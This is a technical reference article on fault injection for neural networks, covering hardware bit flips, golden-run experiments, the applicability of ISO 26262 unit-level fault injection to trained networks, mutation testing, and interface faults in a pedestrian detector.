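# Fault injection in neural networks: limits of software injection and tests of hardware faults on the target processor

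## Faults, errors and how a neural network runs on a chip

Fault injection means deliberately putting a fault, or the effect of one, into a system and watching how the system reacts. Engineers use it on computers in cars, aircraft and satellites, where a wrong result can injure people or end a mission. For neural networks it has two uses. One is to test the trained model as software, though engineers dispute its value for this. The other is to find out what happens when the chip running the model develops a fault, such as a changed value in a memory cell or a failed wire.

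### Fault, error, failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, largely following *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error.

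In a camera system that brakes for pedestrians, a particle strikes a memory cell (the fault) and the number stored there becomes wrong (the error). The error spreads as later calculations use that number. If the network then reports an empty road when a pedestrian is there, the network has failed. The braking software receives only this report, so the network's failure is an external fault for that software, and the sequence of fault, error and failure starts again there.

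A fault often has no effect on the network's output. The program may overwrite the bad value before using it, or may never use it. A wrong weight, for example, does no harm as long as the inputs it multiplies are zero. The main reason for injecting faults is that it is hard to tell by inspection which ones will affect the output.

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, uses similar vocabulary and also divides failures by origin. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers both systematic failures and random hardware failures. According to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of the manual for a safety-analysis tool, a systematic failure has a deterministic cause in development, manufacturing or maintenance, while a random hardware failure can occur unpredictably at any time in a part's life and follows a probability distribution.

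In a neural network, a systematic fault might be a batch of mislabelled training images, or code that swaps the red and blue channels before the image reaches the network. Every copy of the product has the same fault, so running the model on a second, identical chip and comparing the answers would not reveal it. A random hardware fault hits one chip at one moment, so the same comparison could reveal it. Engineers can also estimate the rate of random faults, usually in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. A million cars that each drive an hour a day reach a billion hours in under three years, so a chip rated at 10 FIT would fail about ten times across that fleet in that period.

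The faults discussed here are accidental, unlike bit flips whose locations an attacker chooses. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.

### What the chip does during inference

Inference means running a trained network on new input. Training has already set the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and inference only reads them. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

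$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here $b$ is another trained number, and $f$ may simply replace negative sums with zero. The results, called activations, become the inputs of the next layer.

Nearly all of a neural network's computation is multiplication and addition, so chips for neural networks contain many multiply-accumulate units, small circuits that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. The weights are stored in memory, and the chip copies them in portions to faster memory beside these units. It keeps activations in buffers and overwrites them as the calculation proceeds.

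A chip has far fewer arithmetic units than a large network has neurons, so each unit serves many neurons in turn. One faulty unit therefore amounts to many faulty neurons, as Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (2023). Networks also reuse their weights heavily. Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested small networks that classify satellite images on a microcontroller. The smallest has 840 weights and performs about 215,000 multiply-accumulate operations, so it uses each weight about 256 times on average.

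The control logic consists of the counters, address generators and schedulers that determine which numbers reach which arithmetic unit, and when. The runtime library is the software that loads the model, reserves memory, starts the layers in order and returns the result. A fault in these parts can ruin the calculation without corrupting any of the numbers. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced one such case in a language model on a graphics processor (GPU), where a flipped bit corrupted an address and the processor wrote a correct value to the wrong place in memory.

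### Transient, permanent and intermittent faults

A transient fault is a short disturbance that leaves the circuit undamaged. Particle strikes are the standard example, and dips in supply voltage can have the same effect. Transient faults are a concern for aircraft as well as spacecraft. In November 2025, after an event involving an A320-family aircraft, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt" data critical to the flight controls, and called on operators to install software or hardware protection.

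A permanent fault is a lasting defect. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three origins: defective chips that factory testing misses, weak structures that fail early in use, and wear over the chip's life. The paper's experiments cover language model training, but the defects are in the GPU and would also be present during inference. The usual model of a permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, in which one point in the circuit stays at 0 or 1 regardless of the input.

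Some lasting defects cause errors only occasionally. A degraded transistor may switch slightly late, which is harmless until the chip runs at a voltage or clock frequency that leaves no timing slack. Hardware engineers call these faults intermittent. The term can confuse readers who compare papers, since Avižienis and colleagues use it for a group that includes transient physical faults.

Experimenters have to specify how long transient and permanent faults last, and the durations they use differ with the level of detail. The circuit-level experiments in *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) flip a bit for one random clock cycle to represent a transient fault, and hold it at 0 or 1 throughout an inference to represent a permanent one. In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of object detection, a transient flip lasts for a single image, while a stuck-at fault persists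 across many.

The single-image rule suits activations, which the next image overwrites, but it suits stored weights poorly. The particle is gone almost at once, but inference never writes to the weights, so the flipped bit stays flipped until something reloads them. A camera system working at 30 frames a second would run 108,000 inferences in an hour with the same wrong weight. Further strikes add to the damage, and Guimarães and colleagues built their method around that accumulation. Constant reloading would prevent it, but would take more energy and time than a small device can easily spare. Reloading also helps distinguish a flipped bit, which it repairs, from a stuck memory cell, which will corrupt the new copy too.

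A stuck-at fault also differs from a flip in that it has no effect when the bit already holds the stuck value. The damage can therefore depend heavily on which value the bit is stuck at. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fixed the sign bit of a model's attention scores, the intermediate numbers that set how strongly one part of the input influences another. With the bit stuck at 0, which makes every score positive, perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text) could rise more than 1,500-fold. With the bit stuck at 1, it rose by less than a tenth, because most of the scores were already negative or close to zero.

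### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much a flip matters depends first on which bit it hits. The common 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that form an integer $e$, and 23 fraction bits that form a number $m$ from 0 up to just under 1. For ordinary values they combine as

$$(-1)^s \times (1 + m) \times 2^{e-127}$$

The number 0.5 has $m = 0$ and $e = 126$, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, and the value becomes $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead adds $2^{-24}$, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

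| Stored value | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 32-bit floating point | sign | −0.5 |
| 0.5, 32-bit floating point | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 0.5, 32-bit floating point | lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| 0.5, 32-bit floating point | top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 32-bit floating point | lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |
| 64, 8-bit integer | top bit | −64 |
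| 64, 8-bit integer | lowest bit | 65 |

The top exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, so the flip is always upward. At exactly 1.0, the result is infinity. For numbers of magnitude 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and the flip shrinks them to almost zero. The upward case occurred on real hardware in one of the runs that Chai and colleagues examined, where an injected flip of this bit in a GPU register turned a value of about 0.2 into $6.8 \times 10^{37}$ and the model's output was wrong.

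Eight-bit integers, which many small devices use to save memory, have no exponent. The top bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32 and so on down to 1, so the worst single flip changes a number by 128 steps, half the range. That can reverse a weight's sign, but it cannot produce an extremely large value.

Experiments support the arithmetic for floating point. Mubarik and colleagues flipped the bit at one chosen position in every value of a targeted layer's data, across 16 models. In the 32-bit format, flipping any one of the lowest 15 fraction bits in this way kept every tested model within its quality limit, which for language models was a 1% rise in perplexity. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with seven fraction bits, this was true only of the lowest four.

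The evidence is less clear for integers. On the microcontroller that Guimarães and colleagues used, flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights mostly crashed the program and rarely produced a wrong classification. Flips in the low-order bits caused most of the wrong classifications. The paper gives no mechanism for the crashes, and it is not obvious why a wrong weight would crash a program, so the result may be specific to that software and chip.

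### Golden run, injection, comparison

Most fault injection experiments follow the same routine. The experimenter first runs the system without a fault and records its outputs, a step called the golden run. The experimenter then injects a fault, runs the system again on the same input, and compares the new output with the recorded one. After restoring the system to a clean state, the experimenter repeats the cycle, often thousands of times, depending on how precise the estimate must be. This routine only works if the system is repeatable. A language model that picks its words at random can differ from its golden run even without a fault, unless the experimenter fixes the random choices.

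Guimarães and colleagues compile the network for the microcontroller and keep a map of which memory addresses hold each layer's weights. After the golden run, a debugger flips one random bit among the weights of one layer, and the program classifies the whole dataset again. If every answer matches the golden run, the flip stays in place and the debugger adds another. Once an answer differs, the tool logs the combination of flips, reloads the weights and starts over. Most experiments instead inject a single fault per run, which makes it easier to connect a fault with its effect.

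Each run ends in one of four ways:

- Masked: the final output is the same as in the golden run.
- Silent data corruption: the output is wrong and nothing signals an error.
- Detected error: a check notices the problem and reports it.
- Crash or hang: the program stops, or never finishes.

An error-correcting code in memory can change which of these classes a fault falls into. A common scheme stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. It repairs any single flipped bit, which turns a possible corruption into a masked fault. If two bits flip, it reports the error but cannot repair it.

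Chai and colleagues group detected errors and crashes into one class, detected unrecoverable errors. They flipped a single bit per run in the registers of a GPU running six language models. On average, 21.7% of runs ended in a detected unrecoverable error or silent corruption. In the rest, the flipped bit was masked.

Silent data corruption is usually the most worrying outcome, since a separate circuit can detect that a program has stopped and switch to a fallback. But the term also covers harmless changes. Chai and colleagues apply it when a single token (a word or piece of a word) differs from the golden run, even if the new sentence is just as good. The golden run records the fault-free system's output, which is not always correct. In one test, Mubarik and colleagues flipped a bit in 1% of the values in an image classifier, and accuracy rose from 80.20% to 80.34%. On 5,000 images that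 is a net gain of seven correct answers, probably by chance. At least seven answers therefore changed from wrong to right, and a strict comparison with the golden run would count each one as a corruption. Accuracy can hide changes like these because gains and losses cancel out. Ruospo and colleagues ask whether a classifier that drops from 90% to 88% accuracy is still acceptable, which no injection experiment can determine without a requirement from the product that uses the classifier.

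### Where the fault goes in

Experimenters can inject a fault at several levels, from the data around the network down to the silicon:

- Interfaces: corrupt, delay or drop the data that passes into or out of the network.
- Weights and activations: change the network's numbers in software, usually with no model of the chip.
- Instructions: alter registers while the compiled program runs on a real processor.
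- Circuit model: put the fault into a simulation of the chip's design, or into a copy of the design on a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA).
- Physical chip: disturb the finished processor with a particle beam, a laser or an electromagnetic pulse.

Methods further down the list are generally more realistic and more expensive, and they can reproduce different kinds of fault. As *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out, software that edits weights and activations cannot reproduce a flip in a program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. Using the real chip does not by itself remove that limit. In the microcontroller experiments, the debugger ran on the target processor but only edited weights, so the method was software fault injection on real hardware. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues compared methods in *Pros and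 Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (2021). They rated this kind of injection no more precise than injection into a software model of the network, and placed both below circuit simulation and radiation tests.

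## Does a fault injection test make sense for a neural network unit?

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, includes fault injection among its methods for checking a single software unit (a piece of code small enough to test by itself). Read literally, this also covers a trained network that appears as a single unit in the software design. Engineers can corrupt a weight and rerun the tests, but what they learn from this is disputed.

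### What ISO 26262 asks of a software unit

ISO bases the strength of its recommendations on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that rises with the risk the software must help control. ISO (2018) recommends a fault injection test of the unit at ASIL A, B and C, and highly recommends it at ASIL D. ISO confirmed this edition in November 2024. The test is not compulsory even at ASIL D, because ISO requires an appropriate combination of methods from a list of 14, which also includes code inspection, static analysis and tests derived from the requirements. However, an assessor would want a good reason for leaving out a highly recommended method.

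Fault injection returns at two later stages, when engineers join the units together and when they test the finished software:

| Stage | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D | ISO's examples of what to corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single unit | recommended | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | variables, code, processor registers |
| Integrated units | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | software interfaces |
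| Finished software | recommended | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | calibration parameters |

ISO defines unit-level fault injection as modifying the unit itself for the general purposes of unit verification. Those purposes include showing that the unit follows its design, has no unintended functions, has enough memory and processing time, and contains the safety measures that earlier analysis called for. For the first purpose, ISO gives the example of showing that error detection and error handling work when the inputs are wrong.

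Suppose a unit calculates brake pressure from the pedal position, which can range from 0 to 100%. If the position is out of range for three consecutive cycles, the unit must report a sensor fault and hold the last valid pressure. To test this, a tester overwrites the position variable with 140% for three cycles. The unit passes if it reports the fault and holds the pressure. If it fails because its cycle counter resets too early, the tester has found a defect in the code.

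As a side benefit, the test raises structural coverage, the share of the unit's statements and branches that the tests have executed. ISO also requires testers to measure this coverage. Injected faults trigger error handlers that normal inputs seldom reach.

### The argument for limited use

ISO's list of unit verification methods makes no exception for machine learning. The argument that a fault injection test has limited value for a trained network rests instead on several differences between the brake unit and a network.

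A neural network has almost no error handling. It runs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every input, whether the input is a clear photograph or noise. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the identical Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, notes that deep networks typically have no branching statements. A single image therefore executes nearly every line of the calculation, and an injected fault has no dormant error handler to trigger.

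The tester also has no specified reaction to check. Unlike the pedal position, a weight has no unit, no permitted range and no rule for what happens outside that range. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) takes the place of a formal specification in machine learning. Nobody has specified what the network should do if one of its weights changes from 0.03 to 0.3. The tester can compare the result with the golden run, but a difference does not violate any requirement.

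It is also unclear whether the original value was the right one. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that training can produce a different result each time, even on the same data, and that the resulting models may differ greatly in structure but behave alike. Two equally acceptable networks could therefore differ in almost every weight.

A weight has a correct value in one narrow sense, because the chip should hold exactly the numbers in the file the developers released. A checksum can verify this, and the specified reaction to a mismatch is to reject the file. But the checksum is ordinary code outside the network, so corrupting the file to see whether the checksum works is an interface test.

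Another difference is that an injected fault in ordinary software can represent a plausible programming mistake, such as a reversed comparison. Nobody types in a network's weights by hand. People instead make mistakes such as mislabelling images, using the wrong scale factor when converting a model to 8-bit integers, or loading an outdated file. These change thousands of weights at once and in a pattern, so a random change to one weight does not resemble them. Salay and colleagues make a similar distinction. They regard a neuron that randomly changes its connection during operation as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network, and faults in the network's layout, learning algorithm or training set as specific to machine learning.

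Engineers can test for conversion mistakes better than fault injection does by feeding the same inputs to the original and converted models and comparing the outputs. This closely resembles the back-to-back comparison between model and code that ISO highly recommends at ASIL C and D. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, rule that method out for machine learning components. That seems too strict for a network that a tool has converted for a particular chip, since the unconverted network can serve as the reference.

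It is also hard to decide whether a unit has passed the test. Salay and Czarnecki observe that under ISO 26262 every failure on the test set is serious at every ASIL, because developers can in principle remove all software errors for known inputs. For a hardware part, a very low error rate would be acceptable, because nobody can eliminate random failures. The software rule suits neural networks poorly because they usually get some test cases wrong even without a fault. Injecting a fault into a weight might lower accuracy from 94.1% to 93.8%, and the unit's design does not determine whether that drop is a failure.

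Setting a threshold would make it possible to judge whether the altered network is good enough, but nobody intends to ship that network. The result is useful only if something could turn the shipped network into the altered one, as a hardware fault could. Weight injection therefore has a clearer purpose as a hardware test than as a software test.

Some of the most important systematic faults lie in the training data. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, the network may fail to recognise them as pedestrians. Changing the weights will not expose this weakness. If the test images come from the same collection, they probably have the same gap, so accuracy will look fine before and after the injection.

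O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, comes close to this position. O'Brien, a safety engineer at the certification company exida, lists unit testing, module testing and testing at internal interfaces among the techniques that are "not directly applicable" to typical AI models. The list does not name fault injection. O'Brien mainly argues that engineers cannot trace a requirement to the part of a network that implements it. In the brake unit, by contrast, they can find the lines that handle a bad sensor, break something there and watch what happens. TR 5469 describes a related difficulty. If developers add training data to reduce one risk, they cannot be certain how the new data affects the model, and it may disturb what the model learned about other risks. They cannot test each protection separately, as they would in ordinary software.

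The argument has limits, because some networks contain safeguards. Designers can add a step that clamps activations to the range observed during training, or compute one layer twice and compare the results. Either safeguard gives the unit a specified reaction, so a fault injection test makes as much sense as it does for the brake unit. The argument also doesn't apply to the software that runs the network. TR 5469 separates the models from elements that do not depend on the use case, such as libraries written in CUDA C++, a language for programming GPUs. Coding standards suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the models. A library that allocates memory and returns error codes is ordinary software, so the usual fault injection tests apply to it.

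### The argument that the technique applies

Salay and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They sorted the 75 software techniques in the first edition of Part 6, of which 34 apply to single units, by whether engineers could use them on a machine learning component directly, after adaptation, or not at all. Most of the techniques they considered directly usable are black-box methods, which don't depend on how the component works inside. They also considered fault injection directly usable, although it is a white-box method, because a tester can break links in a network or randomly change its weights.

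A year later, Salay and Czarnecki were slightly more guarded, calling the technique applicable but saying that how faults are injected depends on the type of model. In a neural network, the tester might alter weights at random. In a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the equivalent might be to change the threshold in one question. Changing a threshold is much closer to a programming mistake, and a person could read the altered tree and say what is wrong with it. The case against unit-level injection therefore applies mainly to neural networks and is weaker for simpler models.

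The current wording of ISO 26262 strengthens the case for fault injection in a neural network unit. Both papers discuss the 2011 edition, but the 2018 edition explicitly allows "arbitrary faults" in the unit, including corrupted values of variables. A weight is a number in memory, so a team that alters weights and records the results has arguably done what the standard describes. It is less certain that this serves the purposes of unit verification, because altering a weight does not show that the inference code follows its design and normally has no effect on how much memory or time the network needs.

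Both papers mainly discuss whether engineers can carry out the technique. Neither gives a pass criterion for it or describes a defect found with it. A reader can accept their classification and still doubt that the test is informative.

A calculation by Salay and Czarnecki also helps locate the difficulty. They estimated how many of ISO's software methods remain usable when a component lacks a specification, or when people cannot interpret how it works. For each ASIL $a$ they computed

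$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

The sums run over all methods $m$ of one type, either testing or verification, where verification means methods such as inspection and formal proof. $R(m,a)$ is 1 if ISO recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if ISO highly recommends it. $C(m)$ is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. The averages over the four levels were:

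| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, but not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Interpretable, but no specification | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Testing is hardly affected when a component cannot be interpreted, but about half of it is lost when the component has no specification. These scores cover the methods as a group, not fault injection alone. They still fit the problem with weights, since a tester can read and change any weight but has no statement of the correct reaction.

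Salay and Czarnecki propose to fill part of the gap with partial specifications, which state some properties of the right answer without defining it completely. In one of their examples, adding snow to an image should not change how the network classifies it. A tester could inject a fault and check whether the altered network still has this property. The check gives a clear yes or no without a human having to label the snowy images. However, the result still describes the altered network, so its value again depends on whether the alteration could realistically happen.

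Their report also notes that mutating a network during training is already a form of regularisation, meaning a way to stop a model from relying too heavily on incidental details of its training data. One common version, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network while it learns. A network trained this way may tolerate an injected fault better than one that was not. TR 5469 also describes fault-aware training, in which developers simulate hardware errors during training to make the network more resilient to them. A small drop in accuracy after injection can therefore result from the training method, so it is not good evidence that the network learned its task correctly.

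### Mutation testing as a reply

Altered networks can serve another purpose, which avoids several of these objections. In mutation testing, engineers create many slightly faulty copies of a program, called mutants, and run the same tests on each. If a test that the original passes fails on a mutant, the tests have "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

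An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could kill it. The mutation score measures the quality of the tests, not the program. If someone reverses a comparison in the brake unit and every test still passes, the tests are too weak. ISO names code mutations as one way to inject faults into a unit, so mutation testing is within the scope of the standard.

In error seeding, an older technique related to fault injection, engineers plant known mistakes in a program and count how many the tests find. If the tests find 16 of 20 planted mistakes (80%) and 40 real ones, the engineers estimate that the program had 50 real mistakes and that 10 remain. This estimate holds only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to find as the real ones, and there is no reason to expect that of random changes to weights.

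Annex A of TR 5469 lists test cases from error seeding as applicable to AI technology, but the annex covers only Class I, meaning AI elements that can comply with existing functional safety standards. Models that learn from data generally belong to Class II, for which developers cannot show such compliance directly. A model could move into Class I if its behaviour became completely explainable to people, but that is a long way off for a large vision network. TR 5469 warns that conventional test techniques, especially white-box ones, become less effective or less applicable for Class II systems. The annex is therefore weak support for seeding errors in a pedestrian detector.

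Of the two ways to make mutants of a network, altering the weights of the finished model takes less computation. If the tests fail to kill such a mutant, the test images may be too few or too easy, or the altered weight may have hardly mattered. Ordinary programs have equivalent mutants too, but the problem is much worse in a large network because so many of its weights have little influence.

The other way is to introduce a mistake into the training process and retrain the network. An engineer might mislabel 5% of the pedestrians, remove a layer, or leave out all night-time images. This answers the objection that an altered weight does not resemble a real mistake, because people do make mistakes like these. It also matches the broader view of faults in TR 5469, which lists the data sets, the model and the learning process as relevant to fault models for machine learning.

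Suppose the engineer removes the night images, retrains the network and finds that its test results are as good as before. The test set probably has too few night images, which is useful to know. However, the method cannot reveal a gap that was already in the original data. If that data contained no wheelchair users, the engineer has nothing to remove, and someone has to notice by other means that they are missing.

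Retraining also makes it harder to decide whether the tests have killed a mutant. Two training runs on identical data can end with slightly different accuracy, so a small drop in one mutant may be due to chance. A sensible comparison requires training several copies of the original and of each mutant, then applying a statistical test. With 30 mutants and ten copies of each network, including the original, that means 310 training runs. This is practical for a small classifier but takes a great deal of compute for a large one.

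For networks, mutation testing could address a gap in ISO's requirements. If the structural coverage of a unit is too low, ISO lets engineers justify it with other methods. But a single image gives almost full coverage of a network, so the figure means very little. Salay and Czarnecki mention neuron coverage as one of the proposed replacements. A mutation score would be a more direct way to show that the test set is adequate, because it measures whether the tests detect faults. However, it is evidence about the test data and should not be reported as evidence that the network handles faults.

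### Where the newer AI standards leave the test

TR 5469 returns to weight injection in clause 9.4.4, under the evaluation of vulnerability to random hardware failures. The clause describes the vulnerability of deep neural networks to soft errors (transient bit flips) as low. It suggests injecting faults into individual weights, as a proxy for faults in the underlying hardware, to estimate what fraction of failures leads to safe behaviour. This fraction is related to the safety metrics for hardware. For some classifiers, according to the same clause, engineers can also confidently identify the vulnerable parts.

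"Low" is too broad a description. About a fifth of the bit flips in Chai and colleagues' GPU experiments were not masked, and the result depends on the model, the chip and where the fault occurs. Testing for hardware faults is still a sound purpose, because a particle strike can change one weight and leave the rest alone, just as the injected fault does. Engineers also accept that some hardware failures will happen, so they can use a result expressed as a rate.

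For cars, ISO has since published a document specifically on AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, appeared in December 2024 and concentrates on machine learning. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain how it divides the work with ISO 26262:

| Part of the vehicle function | Document that applies |
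|---|---|
| The complete function at vehicle level | ISO 26262 |
| Parts of the system without AI | ISO 26262 |
| Conventional code inside the AI system, such as image pre-processing | ISO 26262 |
| The AI system as a whole | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The AI model, such as a trained network with its weights | ISO/PAS 8800 |

Under this division, a neural network unit is an AI model and falls under ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts the ISO 26262 process to AI. A safety team therefore has reason not to treat the older list of unit verification methods as a checklist for the network. ISO 26262 still covers random hardware faults, the code that prepares the camera image and the code that checks the network's output. Fault injection is still recommended or highly recommended for that code.

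In the case study by Skoglund and colleagues, an AI model estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. A simple monitor without AI measures voltage and temperature and can block the estimate if it might lead to dangerous overheating. The team applies traditional safety methods to the monitor and the process adapted from ISO/PAS 8800 to the model. Their fault injection experiments disturb the sensor readings that enter the model, so they test the model at its interface. The team classifies these experiments as robustness testing.

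ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers considerable freedom in testing the model itself. The final draft that ISO put to a vote in August 2024 has a clause on methods for testing AI components, but the scope of the published document excludes the details of specific AI methods such as deep neural networks. According to a note that O'Brien quotes from the document, checking the requirements for machine learning relies on statistical tests of safety-relevant performance. Such tests suit a network better than a single pass-or-fail check of its reaction to an injected fault. O'Brien adds that the industry has not yet agreed on how to meet the document's requirements, including how to show that the risk is acceptably low. A team will have to give its own reasons for including or omitting weight injection.

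More specific requirements may come from outside the car industry. TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, but ISO/IEC is preparing a technical specification with nearly the same title, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 is to contain the requirements. According to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, these will cover methods, techniques and architectures for AI in safety functions, and engineers are to use them together with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026.

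## Injecting faults at the network's interfaces

Unlike a weight, an interface usually has a permitted range and a required reaction. The code that receives a camera image can check the image's size and age, and can include a response for when either is wrong. This is conventional code, so a tester can inject a fault and see whether the specified reaction occurs. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots and other embodied AI in simulation, disturbs observations, action channels or timing in this way, then checks the run against safety specifications.

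Software injection is also fairly realistic at an interface, because an interface carries data. If a tester overwrites an image with zeros, the receiving code gets the same bytes as it would from a camera that sends zeros. Injection is less realistic when the real fault has side effects, such as when a failing camera driver also takes up processor time.

### A catalogue of interface faults

The table follows the data through a pedestrian detector. The reactions are examples, since each product needs its own safety analysis.

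| Interface | Injected fault | Reaction to require |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor to preprocessing | missing frame | report a timeout |
| Sensor to preprocessing | repeated or late frame | reject it as stale |
| Sensor to preprocessing | truncated frame | reject it on its length or checksum |
| Preprocessing to network | wrong array shape | refuse to run inference, report an error |
| Preprocessing to network | swapped colour channels, wrong scaling | fail the start-up self-test |
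| Preprocessing to network | not-a-number value | reject the input before inference |
| Model file to runtime | corrupted, truncated or outdated file | refuse to load it, use a verified copy or keep the function off |
| Network to postprocessing | not-a-number score, impossible box | mark the result invalid, not "no pedestrian" |
| Network to postprocessing | result left over from the previous frame | reject it on its frame number |
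| Output to monitor or controller | missed deadline, lost message | time out and switch to the fallback |
| Output to monitor or controller | monitor stops running | treat its silence as a fault |

Data passing from the sensor to preprocessing can be repeated, lost, delayed or corrupted. The *E2E Protocol Specification* from AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardises car software, lists these among other message faults. A checksum detects corruption. *Combining Fault Tolerance Techniques and COTS SoC Accelerators for Payload Processing* (2025), a design for spacecraft, adds a 16-bit checksum to every image that passes between two processors. But a repeated frame still matches its checksum, so the receiver also needs a counter or timestamp.

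*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) presents a toolkit with 94 injection routines for cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The toolkit simulates a silent camera failure by repeating the last good frame, and a silent lidar or radar failure by producing an empty scan, which careless code could treat as an empty road. Another routine delivers camera frames 0.1 to 0.8 seconds late, and a car at 70 km/h travels almost 16 metres in 0.8 seconds. The severity levels are not calibrated against real damaged sensors, so the results can show what a system is sensitive to, but not how much risk it carries.

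Software can also check the image itself. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016) describes a camera for field robots with a simple check on the brightness distribution of its raw images. The check caught some of the faults that the experimenters introduced and stopped further processing, but none of the rules detected another fault. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) proposes a camera self-check whose health signal later stages can use to decide whether to rely on the image. A tester can also inject a fault into that signal.

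**Preprocessing to network.** A runtime library normally rejects an array of the wrong shape, but many mistakes leave the shape intact. *ML-EXray* (2021), a debugging tool for models on phones and similar devices, gives the example of two image classifiers that expect the colour channels in opposite orders. Mistakes in channel order, scaling, resizing or orientation could reduce accuracy by up to 30%. Smaller mismatches are harder to notice. In *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out a cropping step changed classifiers' accuracy by 1.45% to 7.5%. *SysNoise* (2023) reports a drop in accuracy from decoding images with a different tool from the one used in training.

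Swapped channels are hard to recognise in a live street scene, because a red car that turns blue still looks like a car. A start-up self-test can detect the swap by sending a known image through preprocessing and comparing the result with a stored one. To check the self-test, the tester swaps the channels and requires the self-test to fail. The field-robot experiment similarly used a physical marker, a white square with a black cross, placed in the camera's view. The software checked that the square appeared in the expected part of the 3D output.

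Not-a-number (NaN) is a floating-point value that results from undefined operations such as zero divided by zero. Preprocessing can produce it by accident, since some pipelines divide each image by the spread of its pixel values, which is zero if the frame is completely black. Nearly all arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with one is false. A rule that reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5 will report nothing, while a rule that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 will keep them all. Some implementations of the function that replaces negative values with zero also turn NaN into zero. Because this hides the problem from any check on the output, the input needs its own check.

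A tester can inject faults between the model file and the runtime by flipping a byte in the file, cutting it short or substituting an older release. An older file is intact and matches any checksum stored inside it, so the loader has to compare its checksum with the one expected for the current software release. This check will not catch a bad conversion to 8-bit integers, because the developers released the badly converted file and its checksum matches. The conversion spreads 256 levels over the range of values seen in sample data. If the values normally lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. One outlier of 100 in the samples would widen the gap to about 0.4 and erase most of the detail. *ML-EXray* looks for such faults by comparing the converted model with a reference version layer by layer. A jump in the difference at one layer points to the operation at fault, and a difference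 at the input points to preprocessing.

**Network to postprocessing.** Postprocessing turns the network's raw numbers into a list of detected objects. The main requirement is that "no pedestrian" and "no valid result" remain different messages. If inference fails and the output buffer still holds the previous frame's boxes, they will look perfectly plausible, so each result should carry the number of the frame it came from. A flood of boxes is another useful fault to inject. Postprocessing often compares boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. For 100 boxes that is at most 4,950 comparisons, but for 10,000 it can be almost 50 million, enough to miss a deadline. (Limits on values inside the network belong to a different kind of test.)

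The monitor or controller that receives the network's output has to detect when nothing arrives. AUTOSAR warns that loss and delay may go undetected if the software does not call its checking function periodically. A check that runs only when a message arrives will not run once messages stop, so the controller needs a separate timer. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) injected faults into openpilot, a driver assistance system, by altering the images entering its vision module and the values leaving it. The experimenters logged openpilot's alerts and checked for hazards such as following the car ahead too closely. Recording both shows whether openpilot gave an alert before the hazard, after it, or not at all.

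### A frozen frame in a pedestrian detector

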